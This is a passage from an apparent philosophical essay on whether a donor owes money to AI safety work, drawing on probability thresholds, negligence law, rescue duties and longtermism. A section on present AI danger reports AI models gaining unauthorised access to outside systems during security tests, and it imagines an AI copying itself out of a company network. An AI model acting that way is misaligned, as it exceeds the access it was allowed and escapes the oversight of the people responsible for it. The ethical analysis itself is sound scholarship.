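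However, we could also list "humanity survives because of this gift" as a separate outcome. Its probability is one in a billion, so we could then ignore it. Smith gives an everyday example of this problem. In it, one house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, half of it blue and half brown, and you may ignore probabilities below one in 15,000. If you count asbestos as one danger, you must consider it before drilling. If you count blue and brown asbestos separately, each has a probability of one in 20,000 and you may ignore both. It would be absurd for your safety to depend on whether you distinguished the colours.

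*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* describes two further versions, one of which ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. The state in which the catastrophe happens only if this donor keeps the money has a probability of one in a billion. Ignoring that state makes the gift worthless, even though the catastrophe itself remains in the calculation. But such views can also lead to circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

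The other version, tail discounting, ranks everything that might happen from worst to best and ignores both ends. If an AI catastrophe is the worst possibility and has a 10% chance, ignoring the worst ten-thousandth of the probability still leaves almost all of that 10%, so the gift keeps practically all its value. Someone who accepts Buffon's threshold therefore also has to say what it applies to before drawing any conclusion about the donor.

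### Evidence, explanation and expected value

Smith proposes a normic account, which defines negligible risks by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how probable it is. A risk is negligible if its outcome would be abnormal enough to need a special explanation. If a short drive to the pharmacy kills someone, there must be some such explanation, such as failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness. But if one ticket among a great many in a lottery condemns an innocent person to death, drawing that ticket needs no special explanation, because some ticket had to come up. Smith thinks you may therefore ignore the risk of the drive but not the risk of the lottery, however many tickets it has.

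This approach handles the stranger who threatens nuclear war better than a numerical threshold does, because we would want an explanation of how a mugger came to control a nuclear arsenal. It also avoids the asbestos problem, because finding asbestos of one colour or the other is no more normal than finding the more normal of the two.

The account's implications for AI safety work are less clear. If the field prevents a catastrophe, some contributions will have made the difference, and this donor's could be one of them as easily as anyone else's. The gift therefore seems like a lottery ticket, which would mean the donor is not permitted to ignore its small chance of success. But if a single gift of 5,000 dollars saved humanity, people would surely ask how, which suggests that the donor may ignore that chance. Smith allows that different evidence can make the same event more or less abnormal,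 so the answer may depend on how well the donor understands what the money will pay for.

Barrington's alternative, the two-stage procedure, leaves the probabilities unchanged and applies the cut-off to acts, discarding those whose expected duty value is too low. A dose that is a hundred times deadlier therefore remains a hundred times worse. But the procedure does little to justify disregarding the gift. If failing to save people counts towards duty value, the eight expected lives matter as much as before, even if the probability is tiny.

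The quality of the evidence might give a donor a better excuse for ignoring a small probability. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence often cannot give us a definite probability for a very unlikely outcome, and that we sometimes have good reason to round such probabilities down to zero. A ticket in a billion-ticket raffle has a known chance of winning, but nobody could tell from the evidence whether 5,000 dollars of AI safety work has one chance in a billion of preventing a catastrophe, one in a trillion, or a slight chance of causing one. A donor could instead estimate what the whole field will achieve and divide by its budget, but the result is only as reliable as the estimate for the field.

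### Small risks in the law of negligence

Courts have often had to decide whether someone was entitled to ignore a small risk. The best-known American test, the Hand formula, comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

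For example, suppose an unattended barge has one chance in 100 of causing 200,000 dollars of damage. The expected loss, P × L, is 2,000 dollars, so the owner is negligent for refusing to pay 500 dollars for a watchman, but not for refusing to pay 5,000 dollars. The formula has no minimum probability, so it gives the same result for one chance in a million of causing 2 billion dollars of damage.

The English case of *Bolton v Stone* (1951) seems to support the opposite view, that some small risks may be ignored. A batsman hit a ball out of a Manchester cricket ground, and it injured Bessie Stone in the road outside. Balls had left the ground only about six times in some thirty years. The House of Lords held that the club was not negligent, although it could have foreseen such an accident. Lord Reid thought that a reasonable person could disregard a sufficiently small risk, taking into account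 how serious the injury might be. He did not think the difficulty of preventing it should matter, and said that if cricket could not be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, people should not play it there.

Lord Reid returned to the subject in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, which the Privy Council decided in 1966. A ship had leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged other ships. The chance of a fire had been very small, but the Privy Council held that a reasonable person would neglect even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The ship's engineer had no such reason, since stopping the leak would have been easy and would have saved the oil. The company that had chartered and was operating the ship was therefore liable. This makes it hard to read *Bolton v Stone* as permission to ignore every risk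 below some probability.

Helmreich and Pritchard, in *Against the Odds*, argue that due care depends on more than probabilities. They imagine a bus company whose brakes fail only in very rare weather. Its researchers think they have found a way to replace the brakes at no cost, but the board refuses to hear them. The chance of an accident on any one journey may be small enough to satisfy the Hand formula, yet a company that doesn't bother to find out whether it could save lives at no cost is plainly not taking care. Over enough journeys, it is also almost certain to hurt somebody, much like the 10,000 councils that ignored the chemical in their water.

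In most of these cases, someone creates a danger for other people. An AI company that releases an unsafe system is in much the same position as the company operating the leaking ship. The donor has created no danger and merely declines to reduce one, and the common law does not generally require people to rescue strangers.

Helmreich and Pritchard mention one rescue case. A ship's captain learned that a seaman was missing, probably overboard, and kept to his course. The court held that he should have stopped to search, even though there was no reasonable means of saving the man. However, a captain has special responsibilities to his crew, and a donor has no such relationship with the 8 billion people an AI catastrophe might kill.

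Applying the Hand formula to the donor would be very demanding. If we value a life at 1 million dollars, the 5,000-dollar gift to AI safety work has an expected benefit of 8 million dollars, so refusing to make it would be negligent. But so would refusing to give to the health charity, where the same amount produces a benefit of about 1 million dollars. The donor would have to keep giving until the next 5,000 dollars was worth more to them than the lives it could save, which is close to Singer's conclusion. When we impose risks, we can usually satisfy the formula by being careful or by stopping what we are doing, but there is no similar limit on what it would require us to do about risks we fail to reduce.

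The principle in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* carries over more easily. Under it, a risk's being small does not justify neglecting it, but the expense of dealing with it might. If the donor could lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in a billion just by signing a letter, they would have no valid reason to refuse, just as someone with an empty bag has no reason not to throw the rope. If it would cost them 5,000 dollars that they need, or that could save a patient's life, they do have a reason. On this approach, a one-in-a-billion chance gives the donor a small requiring reason that a fairly ordinary cost can defeat, so the probability need not be treated as zero.

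### The catastrophe, the gift or the whole field

Anyone who still wants a threshold has to decide which probability to compare with it. For AI risk there are at least three candidates: the probability of the catastrophe, how much one gift reduces it, and how much the whole field of AI safety work reduces it. The table assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe. For the effect of the field, it uses 0.1%, a figure Gowers applied to a large effort by mathematicians.

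| Probability tested | Buffon: one in 10,000 | One in a million | One in a trillion | Monton: one in two quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: 10% | above | above | above | above |
| Whole field's effect: 0.1% | above | above | above | above |
| One gift's effect: one in a billion | below | below | above | above |

The probability of the catastrophe is the easiest to test. Even the lowest of the median expert estimates, 1% by 2050 if progress is slow, is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. To ignore the danger on that basis, someone would have to be far more confident than the typical expert that it will not happen. But this shows the donor only that the danger is worth taking seriously, because even a very likely catastrophe imposes no duty on someone who has no way of preventing it.

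Applying the threshold to the gift's effect fits the question of duty better, since a donor decides what to do with their own money. With a threshold of one in a million, the donor may ignore the gift's effect on AI risk and support the health charity instead. But the answer then depends on the size of the payment. Suppose a billionaire has 5 billion dollars to spend, and every 5,000 dollars has the same effect. A single gift of the full amount would reduce the risk by one in 1,000, ten times Buffon's threshold. If the billionaire pays in a million instalments, the effect of each one falls below the threshold, so the project never seems worth supporting, even though dividing a gift into smaller payments should not remove the reason to give it.

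Testing the field as a whole avoids this problem. Even Buffon would not have called one chance in 1,000 negligible. But the probability depends on who counts as part of the field, which might include only mathematicians, everyone who works on AI safety, or also the diplomats who could negotiate a treaty. A donor might also object that their own gift could go to a project with no chance of success, whatever the chances of the field as a whole.

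If a million donors each ignored the chance that their own 5,000 dollars would help, they would together ignore a one-in-1,000 chance, the same as the billionaire's. This argument resembles Lundgren and Stefánsson's but is weaker in one respect. The councils' decisions together make a death almost certain, which nobody could call negligible, whereas the donors' decisions together have a 99.9% chance of making no difference and a 0.1% chance of saving everyone. To show that the donors are making the same mistake as the councils, we have to add that a 0.1% chance of saving 8 billion people is too important for them to ignore together. That claim is plausible and consistent with Buffon's threshold, but it concerns what the donors owe as a group, and it does not follow that each of them must give 5,000 dollars.

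## Present danger and future threats

Suppose children sometimes fall into a town's pond. A passer-by who pulls a child out has rescued someone. A councillor who votes to fence the pond may save more children over the years, but nobody is in the water at the time of the vote, and few people would call the fence a rescue. AI safety work is more like the fence. If that takes it outside the duty of rescue, which requires saving a particular person now, donors have much more freedom, because beneficence lets them choose whom to help and when.

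### The relief worker and the plane

Miller argues in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* that the duty normally arises only from a direct physical encounter. He gives the example of a relief worker hurrying to catch the weekly plane to Africa, where he is to direct a famine relief operation that will stall without him. On the way he passes a drowning child. If he stops to save the child, he will miss the plane, and more than one person will die as a result. Miller thinks the worker must still save the child. If that is right, the duty of rescue cannot be part of a general duty to prevent as much harm as possible.

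A consequentialist could reply that the worker should catch the plane, and that our reluctance to say so is a quirk of psychology. Or they could treat stopping as a good rule of thumb, since the rescue is certain and the effects of missing the plane are not (another official might run the operation). Miller rejects both replies because he still believes the worker is strictly obliged to stop even when going on would certainly prevent more deaths. Other people may give up that belief in such a case, especially as the number of deaths prevented rises. If the worker were carrying the only vaccine for a city of a million people, it would be hard to insist that he stop. The example supports giving an encounter extra weight, but it does not show that an encounter outweighs any number of future deaths.

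Present and future conflict more sharply in Miller's other example, in which the Cambodian dictator Pol Pot is sinking in quicksand. If he is an immediate threat to the people around him, you may leave him there to defend them. If he will only harm people later, Miller thinks you must pull him out, though he acknowledges that not everyone agrees. This puts a guilty man's present danger ahead of a future threat to innocent people, and the difference in timing may not be enough to justify that.

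Kortmann (2001), *Liability for Nonfeasance*, a thesis on the law of omissions, quotes the English judge Lord Hoffmann on what he called the "Why pick on me?" argument, that the law has no reason to single out one of the countless people who may be able to help. An encounter provides a reason to single out the person who is there. Miller points out that someone near a victim is usually the only person who can save them. The two people also meet, and may exchange words or looks, after which it would be appalling to walk away. And we claim a say over the space around our bodies, so we should accept some responsibility for what happens in it. Limiting the duty to encounters also keeps it from taking over anyone's life, because most people rarely come across a stranger who is about to die.

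The donor with 5,000 dollars could fairly ask Lord Hoffmann's question, because nothing singles them out from everyone else who could fund AI safety work, and they have met no victim. On Miller's account, they have a reason to help but no duty of justice to do so, nor even a duty to go where rescues are likely to be needed. Miller calls someone who avoids ponds in case a child is drowning in one "something of a moral louse", but thinks that person wrongs nobody.

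Miller concedes that we may have a responsibility to learn basic skills such as first aid, a view he credits Chiara Cordelli with defending at length. This matters for AI because learning first aid takes time now for the sake of an emergency that may never happen. If we owe other people that much, we have at least some duties concerning future emergencies before we meet a victim.

### Taking the pond case apart

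The child in the pond is close by, faces death within minutes, is a particular person, is certain to die without help, and has nobody else to turn to. These features usually occur together in a rescue, so it is hard to tell which creates the duty. Changing one feature at a time makes it easier to see whether the duty depends on it.

Frances Kamm's *Does Distance Matter Morally to the Duty to Rescue?* (2000) compares two cases designed to differ only in physical distance. In both, children are drowning, and you alone can save one of them by putting 500 dollars into a machine that will certainly scoop the child out. In one case the pond is beside you, and in the other it is in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks the duty is stronger when the child is near. Singer and Pummer give distance no moral weight, though Singer grants that nearness may make us more likely to help.

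One explanation of Kamm's reaction is salience. A child splashing in front of us is hard to ignore, and Peter Unger argues that this conspicuousness strongly affects our judgments but has no moral relevance. Kamm replies that a person with extraordinary eyesight could see a stranger suffering far away without acquiring the duty they would have to someone nearby. Her own explanation starts from our prerogative to give our own interests extra weight. If each of us is allowed to treat our own life as a centre, we may also have more responsibility for what is close to that centre. Miller accepts the prerogative but doubts that it explains why nearness matters. He also considers a drone operator who sees someone in peril through a remote camera and has the only drone in the area, and suggests that if such cases became common we might extend the duty to cover them. That seems right, and it suggests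 that nearness matters mostly because of what usually comes with it.

Nearness in time is easier to dismiss as morally irrelevant than nearness in space. Suppose you learn on Monday that a child is trapped in a boathouse that will flood at high tide on Friday. You have the only key, and today's post is the last that will reach her in time. You must post the key today, although she is in no danger until Friday. Singer's principle implies this, and he applied it to much longer delays. When critics objected that famine relief only postpones starvation if the population keeps growing, he answered that we ought then to do all we can to support population control. It would also be odd if Pummer's requiring reasons were weaker because the tide comes in on Friday instead of today. Kamm's argument that nearness matters is about nearness in space.

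A later chance to help does change the case. If there is another post on Wednesday, you can wait until then. People often feel that a future threat is less urgent, usually because they expect to be able to deal with it later, when they will also know more about it.

Now suppose there is no particular victim in view. A footbridge has rotted, and the next person to cross it will fall to their death. You do not know who that will be, but surely you must drag a barrier across the path if you can. On Singer's view it makes no difference whether you know the person's name, and in Kamm's cases it does not seem to matter which of the drowning children the machine picks up. The case is awkward for Miller, because you may never meet the person you save. He could say that the bridge is within your personal space, where he thinks you should not leave hazards for people who might enter innocently. But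 you would have much the same duty if you saw the rotten planks through binoculars and could warn the next walker by phone.

Whether the harm is certain matters more. Suppose a swimmer is waving from far out, and you cannot tell whether she is drowning or greeting a friend. In the earlier case of the rope in the wind, the stranger was certainly drowning and only the throw might fail. With the swimmer, you should at least shout or look more carefully, because finding out takes almost no effort. Whether you should swim out depends on how likely it is that she is in trouble and how dangerous the water is. None of the three philosophers' main arguments was designed for this case. Kamm's machine always works, Pummer requires the helper to know that the effort will probably save lives, and Singer's principle concerns bad things we have the power to prevent, so it needs something like the proportional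 rule before it applies to things that may never happen.

Finally, suppose other people could help. You may be the last hiker to pass an injured man before snow closes the path, or the first of fifty. Singer and Pummer think the man's need gives you an equally strong reason to help in both cases. But if you are first and the others will reliably stop, walking on is unlikely to cause his death. Miller thinks the presence of several potential rescuers also affects who has the duty to help.

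### Identified and statistical lives

Doctors and health economists have argued for decades about victims who can't be identified in advance. In a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money for a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, but will hardly react to news that hospitals will get worse without a new tax, causing a few more preventable deaths. The girl's life is called an identified life, while the others are called statistical lives because we can predict that some people will die without knowing who.

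In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen gave the name "rule of rescue" to the sense that we must try to save a particular person facing death, even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. In 1990 Oregon learned how strong this sense is when it ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness to decide what its health programme for the poor would cover. The first list put splints for jaw pain above surgery for appendicitis, which saves lives but costs much more. After an outcry, the state revised its method.

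The best argument for giving prevention equal weight is that statistical lives belong to real people. Suppose a hospital can treat one dying patient this year, or vaccinate a town and prevent five deaths next year. By next year those five would have names, families and as much to lose as this year's patient. If their names were already in a sealed envelope, it is hard to believe that opening it would change what the hospital ought to do. A hospital that always chose the current patient would let more people die every year. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler made a similar argument about HIV programmes in 2009. NICE, which advises on treatments for the National Health Service in England, declined to adopt a rule of rescue in 2008, partly because future patients are anonymous and may have nobody to argue their case.

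Defenders of the rule can grant the point about names and appeal instead to how the risk is spread. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), Norman Daniels suggested that people may reasonably care about concentrated risk. The dying patient faces almost certain death, while each person in the town faces only a small chance of it. The same consideration made the patient's claim much stronger than anyone else's in the donor's choice, and it has the same weakness when the small chances add up to five certain deaths.

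An AI catastrophe fits neither category well. With the vaccine, the hospital knows roughly how many people will die without it, but not who. If an AI catastrophe were to kill all 8 billion people alive, we know who the victims would be, but we don't know whether it will happen. So only part of the argument for prevention carries over. The people an AI catastrophe would kill are as real as the health charity's patient. But the argument also assumed that five people would certainly die next year if the hospital did not vaccinate, and nobody can be certain that an AI catastrophe will happen.

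### A real and immediate risk to life

European human rights law has had to distinguish present dangers from possible ones because it requires states to protect life. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights reads it as sometimes requiring the authorities to act. Private people are freer not to help. Kortmann notes that an English court would not have held the priest and the Levite in the parable of the Good Samaritan liable for passing by.

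The leading case is *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A London schoolteacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The school and the family reported disturbing incidents to the police for months before the teacher shot and wounded Ahmet and killed his father. The Court held that a state violates Article 2 if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual or individuals" from a third party's crimes, and failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The Court added that this duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. It found no violation of Article 2 because the family had not shown that the police should have known of such a risk to their lives at any decisive stage.

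Courts have stretched each part of the test, which taken literally would exclude almost any threat like AI. In *Rabone v Pennine Care* (2012), a hospital had let a suicidal patient go home. An expert put her risk of suicide at about 5% on the first day, rising to 20% two days later. The UK Supreme Court held that this was enough, reading "immediate" as "present and continuing". In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at an Istanbul rubbish tip and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities nearly two years earlier, and the European Court found a violation although nobody could have predicted which residents would die, or when. In *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025), which concerned decades of illegal waste dumping near Naples, the same court held that uncertainty about the effects on any particular person's health did not remove the duty to protect them.

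Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that experts disagree about how likely this is, but say that the risk is generally agreed to be above zero and that the harm would be irreversible. They appeal to the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious and irreversible harm. They argue that if this is a general principle of international law, it should shape how we interpret the right to life, which would then require states to act before the danger is proven.

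The argument is weakest in moving from precaution to obligation. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal scope, and courts have so far required much more than a risk above zero. The residents lived beside a tip that was a known source of methane, and the patient's 5% risk was for a single day. The median expert's estimate of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe assumes rapid progress and covers the years to 2050, an average of about 0.2% a year. But a state has much less excuse than a private donor for ignoring a risk of that size, because it can regulate the companies that create the danger. That authority also makes Lord Hoffmann's question easy to answer when a government asks it.

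### How present the danger from AI is

Some of the most direct evidence comes from an AI company's assessment of its own systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether its models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend, and whether this could lead to a catastrophe. It claims that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment across everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. However, the company rates catastrophic harm from such severe misalignment, if it did exist, as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Its case therefore depends heavily on the models not being severely misaligned.

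METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk from the company's models in July 2026 was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to the company's safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would show if the risk were higher.

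The review by Jurkovic and colleagues is modest evidence. They describe it as relatively lightweight, and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, the review helps in deciding when to act. Even if AI systems are not yet capable enough to be an emergency, it would be foolish to wait until they are before strengthening safeguards.

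It is also hard to say how long the risk will stay low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November and drew on much more non-public data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, which could speed up the arrival of more dangerous systems. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months, because there are no settled ways of measuring whether a system might try to escape human control.

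Lesser harms have already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. These incidents make it harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation, but they are far less serious than the deaths of billions of people.

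The table compares the pond and the vaccine with an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone alive. It leaves out people not yet born, whose claims raise further questions.

| | Child in the pond | Vaccinating a town | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the victim near the helper? | yes | perhaps | some are, most are not |
| When would the harm come? | within minutes | next year | unknown, perhaps never |
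| Do we know who would die? | yes | no | yes, everyone |
| Is death certain without help? | yes | yes, for five people | no |
| Is the helper the last who could act? | yes | no | no |

On this evidence, funding AI safety work is prevention, and the donor has no duty of rescue in Miller's sense. Given the boathouse and drone cases, delay and distance are not good reasons to care less about prevention. Uncertainty and the number of other people who could act are better reasons.

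Some people could face a situation much closer to a rescue. An engineer could see an AI system copying itself out of a company's network, know that it is dangerous, and be the only person able to disconnect it in time. That engineer would be in much the same position as Miller's drone operator, and would have no more latitude than the walker at the pond. The donor will probably never face such a moment. If the danger does become obvious, stopping it may depend on a few people with access to the right machines, and 5,000 dollars may no longer buy anything useful. So although the donor can wait for better evidence, they cannot count on being able to help once the emergency has begun.

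## Whether high stakes turn optional help into a duty

In peacetime, people are allowed to spend money on luxuries, live with their families and stay out of danger, even if they could do more good by giving these things up. They may lose these permissions in a war for their country's survival. If AI safety work is prevention, it falls under the imperfect duty of beneficence, which normally gives donors a lot of latitude. But the threat of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people may be more like such a war than an ordinary charity appeal.

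### The stakes-sensitivity argument

The comparison with wartime comes from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are the ones that do most for the far future. That is a claim about which options are best, and a non-consequentialist can accept it without accepting any new duties. To get from what is best to what people ought to do, Greaves and MacAskill add a short argument:

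1. When the stakes are very high, the act breaks no serious constraint and the cost to the agent is comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. In the most important decisions that people face today, all three conditions hold.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

The first premise, the stakes-sensitivity principle, is weaker than it may seem. As Wilkinson points out in *How to neglect the long term*, even this version of longtermism applies only to decisions that meet the three conditions. The principle is also compatible with absolute rules. Greaves and MacAskill allow that a parent may always save their own child, and that torture may always be wrong, whatever else is at stake.

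One argument for the principle draws on a common complaint about Kant, who held that you may not lie even to save a friend's life. But that example shows only that high stakes can make a forbidden act permissible. The donor's case requires high stakes to make an optional act obligatory, and the war example is closer to that. Still, the duty in the war example may arise partly because citizens owe one another a fair share of the common defence.

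Greaves and MacAskill describe their stakes-sensitivity principle as very similar to Singer's milder principle, which applies only when we can help without giving up anything morally significant. But if giving 5,000 dollars to the health charity prevents a death, a donor who moves the money to AI safety work lets the patient die. That is surely a morally significant loss, so Singer's milder principle does not require the switch. The stakes-sensitivity principle might, because it requires a near-best option, and saving one life is not close to saving eight in expectation.

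### Latitude as part of the duty

Charlotte Unruh's *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), rejects the first premise. Unruh thinks the premise rests on "constrained utilitarianism", the view that everyone has an unlimited duty to do good and that prerogatives merely protect people from it. On that view, it is natural to think that high enough stakes will override the protection. Unruh holds instead that the duty of beneficence is limited in principle and itself includes latitude. We should help others often enough, but we have no general duty to do what is best for them, even when it would require little sacrifice.

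Suppose two employees go home at five. One agreed to work whenever there is work to do, but may leave when tired. The other agreed to work eight hours a day. An urgent project might override the first employee's permission to leave, but the second doesn't need permission, because the day's work is done. On Unruh's view, beneficence is more like the second contract.

Unruh supports this with an argument by the philosopher David Wiggins about W. D. Ross. Ross held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and repaying kindness, and that any of them can be outweighed by the others. One of these is beneficence, which he described as a general duty to promote what is good. But Ross also complained that utilitarianism ignores "the highly personal character of duty". Wiggins sees a tension between these two ideas and resolves it by making beneficence personal too. On his view,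 a beneficent person helps a neighbour or supports a school because each is worth helping in its own way, without trying to increase the total good in the world. Most of our particular duties to help then depend on who we are, whom we could help and what we have already committed ourselves to, such as education or music.

Suppose a donor's brother died of malaria, and the donor has paid for other people's treatment ever since. On Wiggins's account, that history helps determine what beneficence requires of the donor. They would not be failing in their duty just because the same money might save more lives, in expectation, if spent on AI safety work.

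### Chappell's button cases

Chappell, in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, answers Unruh with a series of cases about buttons. In one, someone is drowning in Singer's pond, and your finger is resting on a button that will send a robot lifeguard to save them. You lift your finger without pressing the button. Hardly anyone would accept your excuse that a rescue would have done nothing for music, the cause you are personally committed to.

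Chappell then adds a second button that supports the arts, but only the first button you press will work. Some people may think you are allowed to choose the arts and let the person drown. But if the rescue button would instead prevent a genocide, choosing the arts would be clearly indecent. Chappell concludes that even if personal commitments give us some freedom to choose, that freedom shrinks as the stakes rise, and it never permits letting people die when we could save them without any sacrifice.

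Unruh could reply to the first case that you owe a rescue to a person drowning in front of you, so you might have to press the button even if beneficence has all the latitude Unruh thinks it has. To test this reply, suppose the button would instead prevent five deaths next year by vaccinating a distant town, or lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by one in a billion. If you lose nothing by pressing it and it harms nobody, it still seems wrong not to press it. Similarly, the employee with the eight-hour contract may go home at five, but if she sees smoke on the way out, she should set off the fire alarm.

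The genocide case is harder to apply to the donor because the button that prevents the genocide is certain to work. If it had only a one-in-a-billion chance of working, and the other button would save a patient's life instead of supporting the arts, saving the patient would not be obviously indecent.

Chappell also thinks Unruh misreads Wiggins, who revised Ross in two separate ways. Wiggins made beneficence personal, and he said that it is "by its true nature restricted", which Chappell takes to mean that it gives us no reason at all to commit atrocities for the sake of a better future. The stakes-sensitivity principle is compatible with that restriction because it already excludes acts that break serious constraints. If Chappell is right, the phrase Unruh borrows from Wiggins does not support latitude about whom to help.

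Wiggins's first revision gives Unruh more support, but Chappell can answer that too, because someone can care about particular people and still help as many as possible. A doctor who cares about each of six patients, and can save either one of them or the other five, can see why five matter more than one without thinking about a "quantity of good". So the personal character of beneficence doesn't by itself show that numbers are irrelevant.

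Chappell's other main argument concerns the word "ought". Unruh asks what we have a duty to do, whereas Chappell thinks good people want to act well, not just do the minimum required. A good person with 5,000 dollars to give away would want to know which gift is most worth making, even if no gift is obligatory. Unruh anticipates this and replies that if helping future generations is merely better, it becomes one of many ways to fulfil an imperfect duty. Chappell answers that fulfilling the duty isn't all that matters. That is true and good advice for the donor. But on this argument giving to AI safety work is at most supererogatory, whereas supporters of the stakes-sensitivity principle wanted to show that people sometimes act wrongly if they do less.

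Unruh is right that we cannot infer a duty to do what is best merely from having a reason to do good. Unruh can also still claim that relationships and commitments affect our reasons to help, at least if they count in addition to the number of people we could help. Unruh allows that they might count instead of the number, but the genocide case makes that very hard to believe. The least plausible claim is that we could have latitude about whether to help even when helping requires no sacrifice.

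### People who would otherwise never exist

Andreas Mogensen objects to the stakes-sensitivity principle for a different reason. In *Staking Our Future*, he argues that an outcome can be vastly better without anyone having a duty to bring it about. He still takes beneficence seriously. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he says that non-consequentialists can believe in very strong duties to help, and the interviewer notes that he pledged 10% of his income to charity in 2010.

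The simplest counterexample is a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is lying under electrical equipment at a television station, suffering painful shocks, and you can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match with an hour left to play. If small pleasures add up, then with enough viewers it would be better overall to let the match continue. Yet most people think you must free Jones however many are watching. To refute the principle, Mogensen needs only the weaker claim that you may free him, no matter how high the stakes are.

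When a reader raised a similar objection, Chappell replied that it is incoherent to think you ought to do something while hoping that you fail. If the viewers' pleasures made it preferable to leave Jones where he is, you should hope that your attempt to free him fails. That is a good reason to doubt that the pleasures add up in this way, but it does not defend the principle against anyone who thinks they do.

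In *Evaluating strong longtermism*, Heikkinen (2022) treats limits on aggregation as a significant objection to the duty that Greaves and MacAskill propose. But Mogensen does not base the case against that duty on these limits, because a small chance of survival is not a trivial benefit like watching football. Mogensen thinks nobody should put one dying patient ahead of a vaccine that would save millions, even if the vaccine gives each person only a tiny extra chance of survival. This strengthens the case for AI safety work, though less than it would if a donor's gift were as likely as the vaccine to save somebody.

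Mogensen's main argument concerns people who would not exist if we acted differently. Almost anything we do affects when people meet and when they conceive children, so a policy that makes life better in 500 years will also change who is alive then. The policy does not make those people better off, since without it they would never have been born. Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem.

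Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper explains the argument with a woman called Hiroko, who would be equally content with any of her options. It seems permissible for her to have a mildly happy child rather than no child, and to have no child rather than a gloriously happy one. Now suppose she can have either child or neither. If both of those choices are permissible, it is hard to see why she may not choose the mildly happy child over the gloriously happy one.

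Mogensen does not present this as a proof. Permissions do not always combine in this way, as Kamm's example of the golfer, the drowning child and the broken appointment shows. But in that example, the risk to the golfer explains why the permissions do not combine, and Hiroko's choices require no sacrifice from her. Mogensen thinks that anyone who says Hiroko must have the happier child needs some other explanation of why the permissions do not combine in her case.

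Mogensen constructs a case with enormous stakes by imagining that Hiroko faces the same choice again and again. If she may choose the mildly happy child once, she may presumably do so every time, and eventually the difference in total happiness will be as large as we like. Tenenbaum's example of the dog in the office shows that the step from one choice to many is open to question. But in that example the colleague with the allergy ends up worse off, whereas nobody is worse off because Hiroko keeps making the same choice.

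Mogensen's explanation is that the chance to create a happy life gives us a permitting reason but no requiring reason. The happiness of a future child might justify a couple in taking on heavy burdens and even breaking promises, but would not oblige them to have the child. Mogensen also considers a version of this view on which we do have a requiring reason not to create lives full of suffering.

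If this is correct, the trillions of people who might live after us add nothing to the donor's duty to help prevent human extinction, though they might still make the gift to AI safety work a much better act. On the second version of the view, however, the suffering of later generations would give us a requiring reason to prevent an AI catastrophe that left humanity alive but condemned them to miserable lives. Southan adds that someone who declines to improve the far future cannot "just play video games instead", since they still have duties to people alive now.

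### Weaker rights for future people

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, gives future people a stronger position. Suppose we can either protect people living 2,000 years from now from the worst effects of climate change or spend the same resources on trivial benefits for ourselves. Floris thinks that choosing the trivial benefits would wrong those future people now, even if a generation living in 100 years solved the problem and nobody came to any harm.

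Floris argues that we can wrong people who do not yet exist, much as we can respect or ignore the wishes of the dead. Future people are "expected persons", meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist, and this is enough to give them rights against us. They have these rights even though our choice affects which particular people are born, because we owe consideration to whoever they turn out to be.

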